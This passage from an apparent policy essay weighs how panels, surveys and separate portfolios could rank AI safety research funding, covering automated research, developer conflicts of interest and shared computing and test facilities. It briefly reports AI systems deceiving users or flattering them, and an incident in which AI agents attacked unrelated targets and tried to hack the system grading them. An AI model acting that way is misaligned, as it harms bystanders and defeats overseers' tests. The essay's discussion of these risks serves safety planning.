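The yearly panel is a large improvement and looks feasible if its members already know the field and have staff to prepare the evidence. The quarterly survey is better in theory but would be hard to run. O'Brien and colleagues took about seven months to consult experts and publish their results, from late October 2024 to May 2025. By then, they write, reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 had raised new problems. They suggest keeping a survey open and updating it continuously.

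Researchers can't change direction every quarter, though. A doctoral student or a new laboratory needs money for several years, and a funder that kept changing its priorities would have trouble attracting either. To avoid this, the funder could apply each new ranking only to money it hadn't yet committed. If its grants lasted two years and their start dates were evenly spread, an eighth of the budget would be available each quarter. The funder could then respond to a surprise without cancelling half-finished work.

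Slowing AI development would help a panel keep up, but would not be enough by itself. Amodei hopes that pacing might give safety research an extra year or two. A panel that took as long as P5 would use more than half of a two-year delay to choose the research.

### What automated safety research would change

AI systems may soon do much of the safety research themselves, which could change a ranking even if the experts' views of the problems stayed the same. Suppose a panel compares two projects:

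| | Project X | Project Y |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | 10 | 12 |
| Cost of researchers' time | $8 million | $2 million |
| Cost of computing | $2 million | $8 million |
| Merit per $1 million | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Merit per $1 million if researchers' time costs 90% less | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Project Y is better value for money today. If AI systems cut the cost of researchers' time by 90%, X would cost $2.8 million and Y $8.2 million, and X would be more than twice as good value as Y. This example ignores the cost of running the AI systems, which would reduce the gap. A panel would therefore need to record why each project was expensive, so that a funder could recalculate the ranking when prices changed.

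Automation would also weaken the case for ranking small projects. If testing an idea cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, a funder could try many ideas and see which ones worked. But people would still have to check the results, particularly when an AI system had helped to test whether AI systems deceive their users. The panel might then do more good by ranking results for careful human review.

Developers would have an advantage in automated research because they can use their most capable systems before anyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments look for ways to encourage the use of AI for reliability and security research. Unless those measures gave outsiders access to the systems, a few companies could end up doing most of the automated research.

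### When experts disagree about which risks matter

Average scores can hide a minority's strong support for a research area, as they can for a novel grant proposal. If the minority is right about which risks matter, a funder who follows the ranking would miss the best investment. The ranking also depends on who answers the survey, because inviting more people from the minority would raise the area's rank without any new evidence.

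Formally verifiable safety divided the IAPS experts, but Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, funds work on formal verification through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, among its teams. A field with a single ranked budget might never have funded these teams.

People who disagree about the risks of AI can still agree on what to research. Schmidt Sciences points out that AI systems already in use sometimes deceive people or tell them what they want to hear. Research on that behaviour can help both those worried about today's products and those worried about losing control of future systems. A panel could look for research like this before trying to settle which worry is more serious, though it would be unwise to fund only that.

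### When the best-informed experts work for developers

Employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, know things about those models that outsiders don't, but they also have a financial interest in what a panel recommends. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer that has to meet regulatory standards can have a reason to understate what its model can do, and that companies may therefore invest too little in finding hidden abilities.

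Public money could also fund research that developers would welcome because it helps their main business. The top-ranked area in the IAPS survey was predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow. One of the experts worried that such research would speed up the development of dangerous abilities as well as guard against them.

P5's conflict-of-interest rule, which let members with a conflict offer facts but not opinions, works when a member has a stake in one or two projects out of many. An employee of a frontier developer could gain or lose from almost any decision about testing, access or computing, so a strict version of the rule would leave them little to discuss. P5's conflicts were usually about getting a project onto the list, while a developer might gain more from keeping something off it, such as a test that could delay a product.

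It would be better for developers' employees to give evidence and answer questions without being members. But members would then depend on what the companies chose to tell them. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could partly solve this. Anthropic has promised such evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and Amodei writes that the company has started working with some. Evaluators could tell a panel which problems look most serious from the inside, if their contracts allowed it and they didn't rely on the developer for most of their income.

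Moving the work to a public body reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by a British technology trade body, describes a new £165 million government programme on AI and biological risks. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. The stated value of their contribution could exceed the public money, though it presumably costs them much less to provide. Officials who rely on this access may be reluctant to annoy the companies. A panel should at least publish such arrangements next to its recommendations.

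The planned standards body would have a more direct conflict of interest. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of its funding, since it would need a lot of computing power and highly skilled staff. If it also set the research agenda, AI companies would be funding the body that chose which tests scientists developed for those companies' products. Funders could avoid this by having a separate body set the agenda.

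### Would one agenda narrow a young field?

AI safety is so new that nobody knows which of its methods will work. A particle physics panel can rule out a weak detector design with some confidence because physicists have built similar detectors before. An AI safety panel would have much less experience to go on, and reviewers tend to mark down unusual proposals even in established fields.

Experts can also leave good ideas off the list. After consulting about 15 specialists, IAPS included 105 research areas in its survey. Only 53 people took the survey, yet they suggested 16 more areas. If funders had treated the original list as complete, researchers in those 16 areas might have struggled to get support, however good their proposals were.

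But a field without an agenda can be narrow too. O'Brien and colleagues worry that funders without guidance will favor the most visible laboratories and fashionable topics. A published ranking might help a newcomer notice a neglected subject. Which danger is greater probably depends on how much funding follows the ranking. If a panel controlled a fifth of the field's funding, its mistakes would leave plenty of room for other approaches, but a panel that controlled nearly all of it could do real damage.

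The simplest protection is to reserve part of the budget for proposals outside the agenda and have different people choose among them. Schmidt Sciences already accepts proposals outside its listed questions, but without a reserved sum, those proposals still have to compete with projects that match the funder's stated priorities.

### What a panel could usefully rank

A panel would have a better chance of setting a shared agenda for resources than for research questions. Scientists who disagree about the risks need many of the same resources, and those resources should remain useful longer than any particular question does.

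**Shared computing** is easy to price. A panel could advise how much to reserve for safety research and which kinds of experiment should get priority. O'Brien and colleagues suggest building on a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing, data and models. Unlike a telescope, a computing cluster can do useful work when only half of it is built, so a funder can start small and has less need of a panel to choose between a few all-or-nothing options.

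Outside researchers may want to ask a frontier model questions, retrain it or examine its internal workings, perhaps before the public can use it. A panel could identify which kind of access would help the most projects and which would create the greatest security risk. O'Brien and colleagues want governments to encourage companies to waive their fees for poorer research groups and to let outsiders study models before release. One of their experts thought this would be the best use of money in the survey's top-ranked area.

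A panel could rank access to AI models highly and still not get it, because the developers own the models. CMB-S4 was ranked first and still didn't get space at the South Pole. A panel should therefore get the developers' terms for access in writing before it builds a programme around their models. It should also ask for access to each new model, since access to an old one may soon lose much of its value.

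Evaluation infrastructure includes secret test questions, software for running tests, and secure places to run them. The case for secure places grew stronger in 2026. Amodei describes an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Few universities could safely contain such agents. Britain's institute already tests models before release, and New York now wants to do its own testing. A panel could work out which facilities each government needs for itself and which they could share.

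These resources also depend on one another, which is a reason to give this job to a committee rather than a survey. A secure facility is of little use without models to test in it, and researchers can't do much with a model without computing power.

### Three possible designs

| | Committee with budget scenarios | Repeated scoring survey | Separate portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | A government institute, preferably with other funders | A think tank or a group of funders | One funder that appoints several programme leaders |
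| Who pays | The same funders, from a pooled budget | Each funder, from its own budget | The funder, with a fixed share for each portfolio |
| If money falls short | Funders follow the committee's decision rules | Each funder stops higher up the list | Every portfolio shrinks, or one closes |
| Most suitable for | Shared facilities | Many small projects | Subjects on which experts disagree |

The committee would resemble P5 but should be smaller and report within about four months. Suppose it wanted £40 million for a secure test facility, £10 million for a team to arrange access to models, and £50 million for computing. With only £70 million, it could keep the facility and the access team and cut computing to £20 million. With £45 million, it could not afford both the facility and the team, so it might advise funders to rent space in another country's facility, keep the team, and spend the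 rest on computing. By writing this down in advance, the committee would keep officials from cutting every item equally and ending up with a facility too small to use.

The panel's main weakness would be its reliance on pooled funding. Each funder could benefit from a shared facility while hoping that the others would pay for it, so the funders would need to commit their money before the panel started work. An institute with its own budget could begin alone, then invite others to join once it had shown that it would follow the panel's advice.

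The survey is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it needs many more experts than IAPS had. The 53 experts in the IAPS survey made 546 assessments, about ten each and five per research area. If they were as consistent as Norwegian grant reviewers, funders would want 8 to 14 ratings per area. For 105 areas, that means 840 to 1,470 assessments, or roughly 80 to 145 experts, even if they were spread evenly across the areas. Only about one in ten of the people IAPS invited took part, so the organisers might have to invite 800 to 1,400 people. If they did that every quarter, experts would stop being willing to help. The organisers could pay participants and ask about only the areas where something had changed. They should also ask what $1 million and $100 million would achieve, not just $10 million.

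A shortage would be harder to manage because nobody would be in charge. If every funder stopped a little higher up the same list, they might all abandon the same area in the same year, and each could reasonably assume that another was still funding it. To avoid this, they would have to tell one another what they were cutting. O'Brien and colleagues think governments could help funders coordinate by publicising the gaps they find.

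Separate portfolios would protect minority views. One programme might concentrate on testing and monitoring today's systems, another on mathematical guarantees, and a third on policy or AI's effects on society. Each leader would choose projects by criteria suited to that approach, without having to persuade the others. ARIA's programme shows that a public funder can back one approach in this way.

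The funder would still have to decide how much each portfolio got, and their leaders would be poor judges of that. Equal shares would be simple but would reward anyone who presented a small disagreement as a separate school of thought. When money fell short, the funder could cut every portfolio by the same percentage, unless this left one too small to keep a working team. It should therefore set a minimum size for each portfolio at the start and say which would close first. Otherwise it would have to choose between the rival views during a budget crisis, without the advice a panel could have given earlier.
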